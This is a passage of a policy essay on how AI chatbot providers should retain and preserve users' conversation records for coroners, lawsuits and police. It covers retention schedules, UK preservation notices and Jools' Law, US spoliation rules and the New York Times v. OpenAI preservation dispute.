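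These terms could make a later death investigation harder. The buyer would hold an adult's chats but might not be legally responsible for them, while a child's chats would stay with a company that has sold its business. Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that it is still unclear whether the company's dataset includes the chats of Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose death led to the Garcia lawsuit. Jones wants the court to pause the sale and cites past US Federal Trade Commission orders that made companies destroy models built on improperly collected data. Such an order would protect children's privacy but could destroy the model that an investigator needs to test. A court could avoid this by having an independent custodian keep one sealed copy for specific pending cases.

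### Locking what is kept

Encryption addresses some of these objections. The provider can encrypt each account's retained chats with a separate key, so a thief who copies the files can't read them. When the retention period ends, the provider destroys the key, which makes the chats unreadable in every backup too.

Encryption gives little protection if one employee can use the key, so the provider can split it among several people. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The provider picks a secret step, say 4, and adds it to the key once for the first person, twice for the second and three times for the third. Their shares are 11, 15 and 19. The first and third people's shares differ by 8 over two steps, so each step is 4 and the key is 11 − 4 = 7. The first person alone has 11, so the key could be 7, 2 or 10, depending on the step. Real systems use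 very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

The holders of the key shares could be the provider's legal department, its privacy officer and an outside trustee. For the most sensitive records, the provider could require the trustee's share, so that two employees couldn't open a chat on their own. A company that bought the provider out of bankruptcy would then receive files it couldn't read without the trustee's help. Access logs that give the reason for opening each chat add a check on the key holders.

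These measures protect better against thieves and curious employees than against the state. A judge can order the key holders to cooperate in a death investigation, as intended, but could also order it in an abortion case. No arrangement of keys can allow access in one case and prevent it in the other. Only deletion removes that risk, so providers still need short retention periods for most chats.

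### Three ways to design retention

A provider could keep all chats for several years, keep only flagged chats, or combine a short record of all chats with a longer, sealed record of the most serious flagged ones. The table compares these options for a hypothetical service with 900 million weekly users and a billion exchanges a day. Each exchange is four kilobytes of text, and flagged conversations make up 0.5% of the total. The storage figures are upper limits because they assume that users delete every chat immediately.

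The service uses the 99.8% classifier from the earlier example, which would flag about 3.1 million users a week, more than half of them by mistake. If it flags each of these people in ten different weeks over three years, it would flag about 49 million people in total.

| Design | Text stored | People affected | What investigators lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for 3 years | 4,380 terabytes | All users, for 3 years | Very little |
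| Keep only flagged chats for 3 years | 22 terabytes | About 49 million, for 3 years | Deleted chats that the classifier missed |
| Keep all chats for 60 days, and the most serious 5% of flagged cases for 3 years | 241 terabytes | All users, for 60 days; about 2.5 million, for 3 years | Older deleted chats that didn't qualify for the sealed record |

Keeping everything would put the privacy of hundreds of millions of people at risk, and the extra years of records would help in too few cases to justify that. The storage cost matters less. At two cents per gigabyte a month, it would be about $1 million a year, though images and audio would add to that.

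Keeping only flagged chats loses evidence in the cases where the classifier failed. The photograph that Adam Raine sent hours before his death scored 0% for self-harm. If he had deleted an unflagged chat containing such a picture, a flagged-only system would have kept no record of the error. The same system would keep sensitive conversations from 49 million people for three years, including nurses, novelists and others who were never in danger.

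The combined design seems best. It keeps the chats the classifier missed, as well as those it flagged, for 60 days, which is just long enough for the worked example. The sealed record is about a twentieth the size of the flagged-only archive because a chat enters it only if it gets a very high score or a reviewer opens it. It is harder to decide how long to keep chats that a reviewer dismisses. Deleting them at once would be best for users whom the system flagged by mistake, but it would also erase any case in which a reviewer wrongly dismissed a real danger, so keeping them for one year is a compromise.

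### A proposed schedule

The schedule below is a proposal, not a summary of what any law requires. The retention period for a deleted chat starts at deletion, for a temporary chat when it ends, and for a flagged chat when it is flagged. If someone reports a death, the provider should pause the retention periods for that account.

The 60-day rule is the one European regulators are most likely to challenge, because it delays erasing chats that users have asked to delete. Before adopting the rule, a provider should assess the privacy risks in writing and state the period beside the delete button. If a regulator rejects the rule, the provider could return to 30 days, with a guaranteed minimum, and promise to freeze accounts within a week of a death.

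| Record | Proposed period | Reason | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved conversation log | Until the user deletes it, or three years after the last login, with a warning first | Users stay in control, and families have time to sue | The user; staff with a logged reason |
| Deleted and temporary chats | 60 days, as both a minimum and a maximum | The worked example needs more than 55 days | Nobody, unless there is a reported death, a safety review or a valid legal demand |
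| Note that a chat was deleted, with times and message count | 18 months | It explains gaps when a death comes to light late | Same as for deleted chats |
| Serious flagged chats | Three years, sealed | California's two years to sue, plus a year of chats before the death | Two key holders, one from outside the company |
| Flagged chats that a reviewer dismissed | One year, sealed | Investigators can check for a wrong dismissal | Same as for serious flagged chats |
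| Classifier scores and human review records | As long as the chat they describe | A score without its text can mislead | Same as for the chat |
| Model versions, system prompts and thresholds | Ten years, or as long as any log points to them, if longer | They contain no users' messages, and an inquest can finish nine years after a death | Authorized engineers; outside examiners on agreed terms |
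| Daily totals for the review queue | Ten years | They identify nobody and show whether staffing was adequate | Safety staff; regulators on request |
| Access logs | One year longer than the record they cover | They can expose misuse after the record is gone | Auditors who can't open the chats |

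## Preserving records for a coroner

If providers delete chats quickly, evidence survives only if someone freezes the right account soon after a death. The UK probably has the most developed official system for this. It relies on Ofcom's data preservation notices, which are available only when a child has died. Lawmakers designed the system with social media in mind, and it fits chatbots less well.

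### How a preservation notice works

The coroner starts the process by writing to Ofcom. In guidance to other coroners, Alexia Durran, the Chief Coroner of England and Wales, explains what the letter should include (Durran, *Obtaining Information Regarding the Use of Online Services*, 2025). The coroner has to give the child's name and date of birth, any email addresses the coroner knows of, and the services that may be relevant. A phone number or username is optional but makes the account easier to find.

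Durran advises coroners to ask the family about the child's internet use unless they can rule out its relevance. The family doesn't have to be certain, and the coroner can send another request if someone later remembers a different app. The questions can still be hard on relatives, and Ofcom's *Preserving information about a child's online activity following a coroner's request* (2025) acknowledges the strain on families who may have to search a dead child's device for account details.

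Ofcom then issues the notice, as it has been required to do since September 30, 2025. It usually sends companies a draft before it formally demands information, but it skips that step here to improve the chance of saving the data (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2025). Ofcom can also send a notice to relevant people other than the service itself, according to the law firm Bevan Brittan (*Coronial investigative powers social media and the death of a child*, 2025). This might help when an app maker and a model provider each hold some of the records.

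The service must search for the child's data and take reasonable steps, without delay, to prevent its deletion. The service then reports to Ofcom, which informs the coroner. Bevan Brittan notes that anyone who receives a notice and deletes or alters the data to keep it from the investigation commits a criminal offense. Because the offense requires intent, it doesn't cover accidental deletion, which is probably the greater danger at a chatbot company. Engineers might preserve the conversation log but forget an automatic job that clears old classifier scores from another database.

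A preservation notice protects only records that still exist when the company receives it. If a child deleted a chat in March and the company erased its own copy in April, a later notice can't recover it.

The hold lasts a year. During that time, the coroner can request the data from the service or through Ofcom, extend the hold, or release the service early. If the coroner does none of these, the hold lapses and the service may delete the data. Each extension can last up to six months, and a coroner can request any number of them. The coroner is responsible for tracking the end date, so a busy office could lose evidence by missing it. A provider could prevent this by emailing the coroner a month before the hold ends.

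### Whether the required data fits a chatbot

In December 2025, Ofcom finalized its guidance on what services must keep. These records include content, metadata, search requests, friend lists and channels followed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted statement on consultation on data preservation notices*. The table matches each item to the closest equivalent a chatbot company might hold.

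| Data on Ofcom's list | Closest chatbot record | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Conversation log, including images and audio | Well, if the company also keeps edited messages and any deleted chats still on its servers |
| Metadata | Message times and login details; arguably the model version | Partly, because a company could take it to mean only times and devices |
| Search requests | Web searches that the chatbot ran for the child | Partly, because the model often words the search itself |
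| Friend lists | Usually nothing; perhaps a linked parent's account | Badly |
| Channels followed | Characters or custom chatbots the child used | Only on some services |

None of these items clearly covers the system prompt, stored memory, classifier scores or human review records. The Online Safety Act, which gives Ofcom its powers, is broader. Durran lists the act's examples of information Ofcom can obtain, including how a child came across content and what part algorithms or particular features played. A chatbot's reply depends on the model, its instructions and its memory of the user, so Ofcom could probably require a company to keep its records of all three.

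Classifier scores and reviewers' notes are less clearly covered. They show how the company responded to a child's messages, so its lawyer could argue that they aren't information about the child's use of the service. Ofcom could settle this by naming these records in any notice it sends to a chatbot company. Until then, a provider should preserve everything linked to the account. It should also keep the model version and system prompts identified in the log, because a hold on one child's data might not stop engineers from deleting a model that millions of people used.

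### The Roome case

Julian Sweeney, a 14-year-old from Gloucestershire known as Jools, died on April 13, 2022. ChatGPT did not exist yet, but his case shows what investigators can lose when nobody tells a company about a death.

His inquest that September took less than 30 minutes, and the coroner heard no live witnesses. The coroner noted in the conclusion that police had confirmed no third party was involved, nobody had found a suicide note, and his family could not explain why he might have taken his own life.

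The police had learned little from his devices, according to a later High Court ruling (Warby and Williams, *R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire*, 2026). The detective who searched his phone had no training in digital forensics and looked only at what an ordinary user could open. She saw nothing on Snapchat because it was logged out. She asked TikTok for his data, but the company refused without a court order, which she couldn't get because she wasn't investigating an indictable offense (a crime serious enough for a jury trial). Police could face the same obstacle in any suspected suicide. Coroners have their own power to demand documents, but TikTok's lawyer told the court that the coroner had never contacted the company.

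Julian's mother, Ellen Roome, sold her business to investigate. In April 2024, she gave TikTok the details of two more accounts that she believed were his. TikTok had already deleted some of his behavioral data under its normal retention policy before anyone notified it of his death. It still had his login records and lists of the videos he had liked. The limited data Roome obtained showed about 30 logins a day and included links to videos that were no longer available. She believes TikTok had removed them as inappropriate, although the people who posted them could also have taken them down.

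Roome has suggested that her son may have been attempting a dangerous online challenge and did not mean to die. Investigators she hired found that a stranger posing as a friend had sent him a link on Instagram a week before his death, and they found no sign that he used his account afterward. They thought he might have lost control of the account and then been blackmailed, but they couldn't confirm it. If the data TikTok deleted included a record of what he watched on his last evening, that record could have helped test whether he was attempting a challenge.

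On July 16, 2026, the High Court ordered a fresh inquest because the first inquiry was insufficient and new evidence had emerged. TikTok did not oppose the order, though its barrister called some of the allegations against it "extraneous and unsubstantiated". Roome is also suing two TikTok companies in Delaware, and they have asked the court to dismiss the case. The High Court did not decide whether TikTok played any part in Julian's death, and the judges wrote that they couldn't know whether a new inquest would reach a different conclusion.

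Barristers at Doughty Street Chambers (2026) caution that the ruling was not only about social media. The court also relied on witnesses the police had not interviewed and on Roome's own account of finding her son, and either might have justified a fresh inquest. But the barristers add that a coroner can't know how useful online data will be before seeing it, which makes a decision not to ask for it hard to defend.

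### Jools' Law

Roome also campaigned for a change in the law, which Parliament passed as section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. "Jools' Law" will require a senior coroner in England and Wales to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning that the body of a child aged 5 to 17 is in the coroner's area. The coroner won't have to do so if the death needs no investigation, or if satisfied that the child's internet use has no relevance to the death. Notification will therefore be the default, whereas today nothing happens unless the coroner decides to ask for a hold.

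The coroner's deadline of five working days is usually a calendar week. If the coroner learned of a death the same day and Ofcom issued its notice as soon as it heard, many deleted chats would still exist under a 30-day deletion period, but temporary chats that last 72 hours would already be gone. Public holidays can extend the deadline. A coroner who learned of a death on December 23, 2026, would have until January 4, 12 days later.

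The law also shortens the first hold from a year to six months. This seems reasonable if Ofcom will send notices after many more deaths, most of which will turn out to be unrelated to the internet. But it gives coroners less time, and neither period would have been long enough for Roome. If TikTok had received a notice a week after Julian died, a six-month hold would have ended in October 2022, three weeks after the inquest. A one-year hold would have ended in April 2023, a year before she gave TikTok the two extra accounts. Keeping the data until the High Court's ruling would have required eight six-month extensions of the first six-month hold, and coroners have little reason to request any extension after closing a case.

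By late July 2026, only one technical provision of Jools' Law was in force. It took effect on June 29 and concerns regulations that would list the kinds of services to receive notices automatically. The provision allows these regulations to refer to a document that changes over time, such as a register of large services, so the government could keep the list current without passing new regulations for each addition. There were no such regulations in September 2025, when Durran wrote that Ofcom only had to notify services the coroner had named.

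Whether the list covers chatbots matters because a coroner who notifies Ofcom under Jools' Law may have the child's name and date of birth but know nothing about the child's online life. If the list covers only social media, Ofcom could freeze the child's TikTok account within days while a chatbot company that nobody had contacted kept deleting chats.

The new duty and the shorter hold won't apply in Scotland or Northern Ireland, where a first hold will still last a year. In Scotland, which has no coroners, public prosecutors called procurators fiscal investigate sudden deaths and request information from Ofcom under their common law powers (Ofcom, 2024). A Scottish family would therefore still depend on the prosecutor to ask for a hold, but it would last twice as long as the shorter hold before needing an extension.

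### The first 119 requests

Coroners made 119 preservation requests between September 30, 2025, and May 29, 2026, and services complied with all of them, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). In the same period, coroners asked Ofcom to obtain data seven times, all in 2026, and the services responded each time.

The compliance figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much evidence the notices saved, since a service that searches properly and finds no account has presumably complied too. Companies don't always cooperate with Ofcom's other demands. By November 2025, Ofcom had found three services, including the message board 4chan, in breach of its general information notices. Perhaps coroners have mostly named large companies that were likely to cooperate anyway.

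The 119 requests probably concern far fewer than 119 children, because Ofcom appears to count each service separately and a teenager may use half a dozen apps. Hertfordshire's coroner accounted for 17 requests in the first five months of 2026.

The gap between 119 holds and seven requests for data may not mean that most holds are unnecessary. Coroners can ask a service for data directly, and Ofcom's count wouldn't include those requests. Many of the investigations were also recent. The seven requests came from Surrey, Manchester City and Greater Manchester North, which had all requested holds in 2025, 12 in total. Coroners who requested holds in 2026 may not be ready to request data yet. Even if they never do, a hold places little burden on the service and gives nobody outside it access to the child's messages.

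Requests through the system rose from 13 in January to 44 in March, then stopped in April and May. Ofcom does not explain why. The requests came from only 18 coroner areas, about a quarter of those in England and Wales. Whether a child's records are preserved may therefore depend on whether the local coroner usually asks, which is a good argument for automatic notification.

The figures do not show whether any notice went to a chatbot company. Ofcom has refused to name the recipients because the law restricts what it can disclose about individual businesses.

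### Deaths the system misses

Ofcom can't issue a preservation notice when the person who died was an adult. If a 17-year-old spends months confiding in a chatbot and dies a week after turning 18, the coroner can't ask Ofcom to have the account's data preserved, even though most of the messages came from a child. A notice also wouldn't be available in a case like that of Charlotte Leader, who was 23. A coroner can still demand documents from a company under Schedule 5 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which covers deaths at any age. But this works best when the coroner already knows what to ask for, and the records may be gone by then.

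A hold preserves messages without showing them to anyone. The coroner decides later whether to request them, and can ask for only the relevant part. This weakens the privacy argument for treating adults differently, which is that many would not want their parents or spouse to read what they told a chatbot. Automatic holds after every adult death would be excessive because most adults die of causes such as heart disease or cancer. I think there is a strong case for the much narrower policy of letting coroners request a hold in a suspected suicide.

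Some chatbots are also outside the Online Safety Act. The law firm RPC summarizes Ofcom's position in *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (RPC, 2026). The Act covers a chatbot if it is part of a service where users share content with each other, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it publishes pornographic content. A chatbot that only talks to its user, with none of these features, is exempt, so a companion app could fall outside the Act even if a child uses it every evening.

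Coverage can be unclear even within one product. ChatGPT can search the web, which probably brings at least some of it under the act. Suppose a girl asks such a chatbot to look up train times, then talks to it about self-harm for two hours without triggering another search. A notice covering her use of the service ought to include both conversations, but a company could argue that only the search feature is regulated. Ofcom has said that images and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally not covered, and a company might argue the same about text. A provider that wants to help shouldn't rely on this distinction. It can freeze the whole account when a coroner writes, whether or not the act applies.

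The coroner also has to know that a chatbot was involved. Parents may recognize the social media apps on a child's phone but not realize that one of them contains a chatbot, or that the child used another in a web browser. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) suggests that coroners should assume some use unless they learn otherwise, and adds that some children turn to chatbots for companionship. Since Durran describes a notice as a quick way to check whether a service can locate an account, a coroner could routinely name the most popular chatbots that the act covers. This would be a small but real intrusion, because each company would learn that a particular child had died.

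A child may have signed up with a false birthday or a parent's email address, so a provider that searches only for the child's name could miss the account or preserve a stranger's instead. The provider should check every identifier the coroner supplies and ask for more before reporting that it found nothing.

Parents can't request a notice themselves. Since November 11, 2026, services on an Ofcom register have had to tell bereaved parents how to request information and respond to them promptly, but the rules don't require services to disclose anything (Ofcom, *Guidance*, 2025). If a parent discovers a chatbot account after the inquest has closed, as Roome did with more TikTok accounts, the records may survive only if the company chooses to keep them.

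### Plans to cover more chatbots

The 2026 act that contains Jools' Law also gave the government the power to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act, but the government has not used that power yet. On December 8, it opened a seven-week consultation on how to do so, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Ministers are asking how to close the gap in the law, rather than whether to, and propose a new category of AI services supervised by Ofcom, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026).

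The proposals focus on illegal content, including material that encourages suicide. Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk that their chatbots produce it. Ofcom could impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, on those that failed to do so. The department's announcement does not mention preservation notices. If the regulations extend only the duties on illegal content, Ofcom might be able to fine a chatbot company for encouraging a child's suicide but not order it to keep the conversation. The government could avoid this by stating in the regulations that Ofcom's powers to preserve and obtain a dead child's data apply to the new category, and by including chatbots in the list of services that receive notices automatically.

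## Preserving records for a lawsuit or police investigation

When a British child dies, Ofcom can order a chatbot company to freeze the child's account. No US regulator does this for dead users, so the company usually has to recognize for itself that a lawsuit is likely and issue a legal hold, an internal order to stop deleting relevant records. If it waits too long, a court may find spoliation, meaning that the company lost or destroyed evidence it had a duty to keep.

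### When the duty begins

A company must start preserving evidence when it reasonably anticipates litigation, which can be months before anyone sues. The test is objective, so a company can't delay the duty by failing to consider whether it might be sued. In Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court (2023), a California appeal court explained that the duty begins when a lawsuit is probable or likely to arise from an event, not when it is only a remote possibility. The school district had lost video connected with an alleged sexual assault on a student, and the judges agreed that its duty to preserve evidence had begun before the loss.

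The answer depends on the facts of each case, but the table shows how a court would probably treat the events most likely to alert a chatbot company.

| Event | Has the duty begun? | How the company could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own alert about a living user | Usually not | No death to connect it with |
| Staff link a flagged account to a death | Very probably | Safety staff don't tell the legal department |
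| A news report blames the chatbot for a named person's death | Probably | The press office treats it only as bad publicity |
| A family's email describes the chats | Probably, even without a threat to sue | Customer support handles it as a request to close the account |
| A lawyer's letter | Yes | The letter arrives after routine deletion |

An alert alone is too weak a trigger for preserving records, because so few alerts are followed by a death, and fewer still by a lawsuit. This changes once staff connect an alert with a death. OpenAI employees contacted the Canadian police after learning of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so by then the company knew it had banned the shooter's account months earlier. It would find it hard to argue that a lawsuit was still a remote possibility, even if no family had written to it.

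An email from the family is the most useful trigger for preserving records because it may arrive while deleted chats still exist. But if a parent asks customer support to close a dead child's account, an agent who agrees could start deleting the chats. Waiting for formal notice is worse. The Raines sued 137 days after Adam died, more than four times OpenAI's 30-day limit for keeping deleted chats. Freezing one account takes little effort, so a provider should do it at the first credible report of a death and let its lawyers decide afterward whether the law required it.

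Families also have a duty to preserve records once they expect to sue, so they shouldn't wipe the dead person's phone or delete the chatbot account. A company that is unlikely to be sued, such as the provider of the model behind another firm's app, may have no such duty until it receives a subpoena. The family's lawyer should therefore write to both the app's developer and the model provider to ask them to preserve their records.

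### What a court can do about lost evidence

In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies only if the company should have kept the record, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it. If the company deleted a chat that survives in full on the dead person's phone, that copy replaces the lost one and the rule imposes no penalty. The phone wouldn't contain classifier scores or reviewers' notes, so it can't replace those if the company deletes them.

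If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the family's lawyers tell the jury about it. The harshest penalties are instructing the jury to assume that the record was unfavorable to the company and ruling against the company outright. These require a finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, and even gross negligence isn't enough. OpenAI (2025) argued in the New York copyright litigation that spoliation sanctions require proof of intent, but only the harshest ones do.

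Most of the death suits are in California's state courts, where a judge can make a party pay money, exclude its evidence (an evidence sanction), treat a disputed fact as proved (an issue sanction) or, in extreme cases, decide the case against it. California has a safe harbor for records lost through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system, but the Victor Valley court held that it gives no protection once the duty to preserve has begun. The trial judge in that case had imposed evidence and issue sanctions on the school district despite finding it negligent rather than dishonest. A careless company could therefore fare worse in California state court than in federal court. If it lost a user's classifier scores, for example, a state judge might treat it as proved that the system had flagged the user.

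If a party willfully suppressed evidence, a California jury may also hold that against it, and knowingly destroying evidence to keep it out of a trial or official inquiry is a misdemeanor. But under the state Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court, a family can't sue an opponent for damages over the destruction itself.

A company may have to follow federal and state rules on preserving records at the same time. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI while related state cases continued, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

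### Police preservation requests

Under a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), any federal, state or local government agency can require a provider to preserve records it already holds while the agency seeks a warrant or other legal process. No judge has to approve the request. The hold lasts 90 days, and the agency can renew the request for another 90. The request doesn't require the provider to disclose anything, and police ordinarily need a warrant to read the chats.

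The statute's definition of a government agency seems to include a county coroner or medical examiner. This could matter in a suspected suicide, where the police may have no crime to investigate. Families, private lawyers and foreign police can't use the statute. Lebanese officers investigating Mathias Habib's death, for instance, would have to go through the US authorities.

It is less certain that the statute covers chatbots. Congress wrote its categories of provider in 1986 for email and remote data processing. A service that stores and processes users' chats probably fits the remote data processing category, but a company could dispute that.

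Even with a renewal, a police hold lasts only 180 days. The inquest into Luca Walker's death took place about ten months after he died, and a family in California generally has two years to sue. When a police hold expires, a provider should check whether it now anticipates a lawsuit before it resumes deletion. A police request covers only the records that exist when it arrives, so if a suspect is still using the chatbot, police have to send another request to preserve the newer chats.

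The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that making a provider copy someone's account without any suspicion is an unconstitutional seizure. A federal appeals court disagreed in United States v. Rosenow (2022), partly because the user could still access his account. Kerr's objection is weaker when the user is dead. A fake preservation request is less dangerous than a fake disclosure request because the sender doesn't see the records, so the provider can preserve them first and check who sent the request afterward.

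### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats

In the New York copyright litigation, a court tried to preserve chatbot records without knowing which users mattered. The New York Times sued OpenAI on December 27, 2023, and wrote to the company four weeks later about preserving ChatGPT's output. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that it would be "not feasible" to keep every chat indefinitely, and continued to erase chats that users deleted. In its 2025 brief, OpenAI faults The Times for not objecting until December 2024, but News Plaintiffs (2026), the newspapers' motion for sanctions, cites a March 5, 2024, email from The Times that may have been a reply.

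Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but on May 13, 2025, she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order included chats that users had deleted and data covered by statutory erasure rights, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. She considered it too early to decide whether preserving all this data was proportionate.

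OpenAI objected that the order would break its promises to users, complicate its compliance with privacy laws around the world and require months of engineering. It also pointed out that the newspapers themselves estimated that only 0.006% of the chats might be relevant. If that share held across the 60 billion records that OpenAI counted, it would come to 3.6 million chats.

OpenAI proposed a narrower approach. It would preserve the accounts of any users the newspapers could identify as having generated relevant output. It would also provide two anonymized random samples, one of the chats it normally kept and one that included chats due for deletion, so that experts could check whether the deleted chats differed. The newspapers rejected the proposal. On June 26, District Judge Sidney Stein left Wang's order in place, calling it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because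 they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025)).

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve new chats as of September 26, four and a half months after it began. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside. The agreement excluded chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and it required OpenAI to continue preserving data from selected accounts. For future chats, the newspapers accepted terms close to OpenAI's original offer.

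The order may have accidentally preserved evidence in some death cases. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes the stored data as covering April to September 2025, presumably because chats that users deleted in mid-April still existed on May 13. Any chat that Adam Raine deleted on the day he died was due for erasure by May 11, two days before the order. If an American user died that July, the store might still hold chats they had deleted, although the family would probably need a court's permission to use records kept for a different case.

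### Handing over the logs

The newspapers had asked for 120 million chats and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI later proposed a keyword search instead, but Wang rejected the proposal and ordered it to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI warned of "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal trial court. Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. He accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere, but found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the existing limits on who could see the logs protected them adequately (National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026)). He also noted that users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike the targets of a wiretap.

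By then, OpenAI had already delivered the logs, with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per chat. Wang called them "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on January 22. Too much redaction can make evidence as useless as deleting it, but OpenAI could undo the redactions because it still had the originals.

Whitford's *OpenAI faces possible expanded ChatGPT log production as US discovery closes* (2026) reported that in February Wang told OpenAI to clarify the status of another alleged store of chats. On March 9, she ordered OpenAI to agree with the plaintiffs on how to protect users' privacy and then produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. These logs predate a filter that OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted text, so they could be more revealing than later ones. She postponed a decision on sanctions, according to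 Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### The dispute over alleged deletion

The newspapers filed a full motion for sanctions on July 9, alleging that OpenAI erased billions of consumer chats after The Times sued, including temporary chats and those that users had deleted. They also allege that OpenAI made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them on at least 24 occasions. More than a million of the chats chosen for the sample of 20 million allegedly disappeared while the preservation order was in force, and OpenAI substituted others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.

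The most serious allegation is that OpenAI considered how to comply with the May order, decided it would be hard, and took no steps. OpenAI's brief of May 23, 2025, contradicts this by describing "provisionally retaining" certain chats in a separate legal hold database. Both accounts could be partly right if the database held only some of the chats that the order covered. Much of the testimony the newspapers rely on is redacted in the public copy of the motion, so outsiders can't determine which account is right.

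The newspapers want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million sample, to accept as fact that ChatGPT often reproduced their work, and to tell the jury so. They rely on both levels of Rule 37(e), and on a separate part of Rule 37 that lets judges punish parties for disobeying a court order.

OpenAI responded in mid-August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent producing evidence, and argued that the sanctions motion mischaracterized routine discovery practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet, so the deletions remain allegations.

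### When the account is known

Most of OpenAI's objections to the May order don't apply after a death. The newspapers couldn't name the users whose chats they needed, but a family usually can. The company can then preserve that account's records without searching anyone's chats. OpenAI itself proposed preserving identified accounts as the "privacy-conscious" alternative, so it would struggle to argue that doing so for one dead person was too burdensome.

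Families may still ask for other people's chats, for example to show that the chatbot often gave the same dangerous reply. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) reports that Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, "absolutely" expects discovery requests like the newspapers' in suits over psychological harm. A de-identified sample of chats the company already keeps would probably be enough. OpenAI's brief cites a 2024 case, Griffith v. TikTok, in which the judge declined to punish TikTok for continuing to delete data after two weeks, partly because the company had offered a sample. Rerunning the preserved model could answer some of the same questions without using anyone else's chats.

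A San Francisco case from April 2026 shows how fast a court can deal with one account, though it did not involve a death. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk and threaten her. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026) asked the court to order OpenAI to block his access and "preserve and produce" his complete chat logs and account activity records. Her lawyers argued that a preservation order would not burden OpenAI because the lawsuit already obliged it to keep the chats.

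She sued on April 9. Four days later, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give her lawyers the chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The article doesn't mention a separate order to preserve the logs. The deadline for handing them over was eight days after she sued, whereas The Times waited almost two years for the first version of its sample.

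The case also shows why a company should log every report it receives. According to Bloomberg Law, OpenAI said it first learned of the problem on April 8 and suspended the man's account that day. Doe alleges that she reported the man by name the previous November and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling". If a court had to decide when OpenAI should have expected a lawsuit, its answer could differ by about five months depending on which date it used.

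### Running a hold

A provider needs to design its hold procedure before anyone dies, because the deadlines leave too little time to do so afterward. Staff should take the steps below in order, although the first two should happen on the same day.

1. Identify the accounts. Staff should search for every email address, phone number and device they know of, and look for second accounts like the one the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened after his ban. This step fails if the company demands a death certificate before it starts, since the chats may expire while the family waits for one. It can freeze the account on a credible report and ask for proof later.

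2. Suspend deletion. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product line. An engineer could put a marker on the account that every deletion program has to check. One program that ignores the marker is enough to defeat the hold, and blocking a user's access doesn't necessarily stop deletion. To test the marker, the company can place a hold on a dummy account, delete a chat from it, and see whether the chat is still there after the normal deletion date.

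3. Copy the linked records. These include the classifier scores, the human review records, and the model version, system prompts and thresholds that applied to each reply. The usual mistake is to save the conversation and forget the versions it points to, which another team may retire as part of ordinary maintenance. Staff should also open the copy and search it, because a compressed file that nobody can search is little use to an investigator.

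4. Record the gaps. The company should list what had already gone, when it went, and whether the user, a schedule or a member of staff deleted it. A list written that week can later help to show that the company took reasonable steps. If staff fill a gap without recording it, they can mislead everyone. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's substitutions left too few chats in the sample in which ChatGPT had drawn on live web pages.

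5. Assign custody. One named person should be responsible for the hold, with a deputy, and should give an outsider the fingerprint of the copied log. This step fails when the person leaves or can't explain what happened. In the copyright case, Wang found that OpenAI's chosen witness "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" to testify, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported, and the company had to produce him again.

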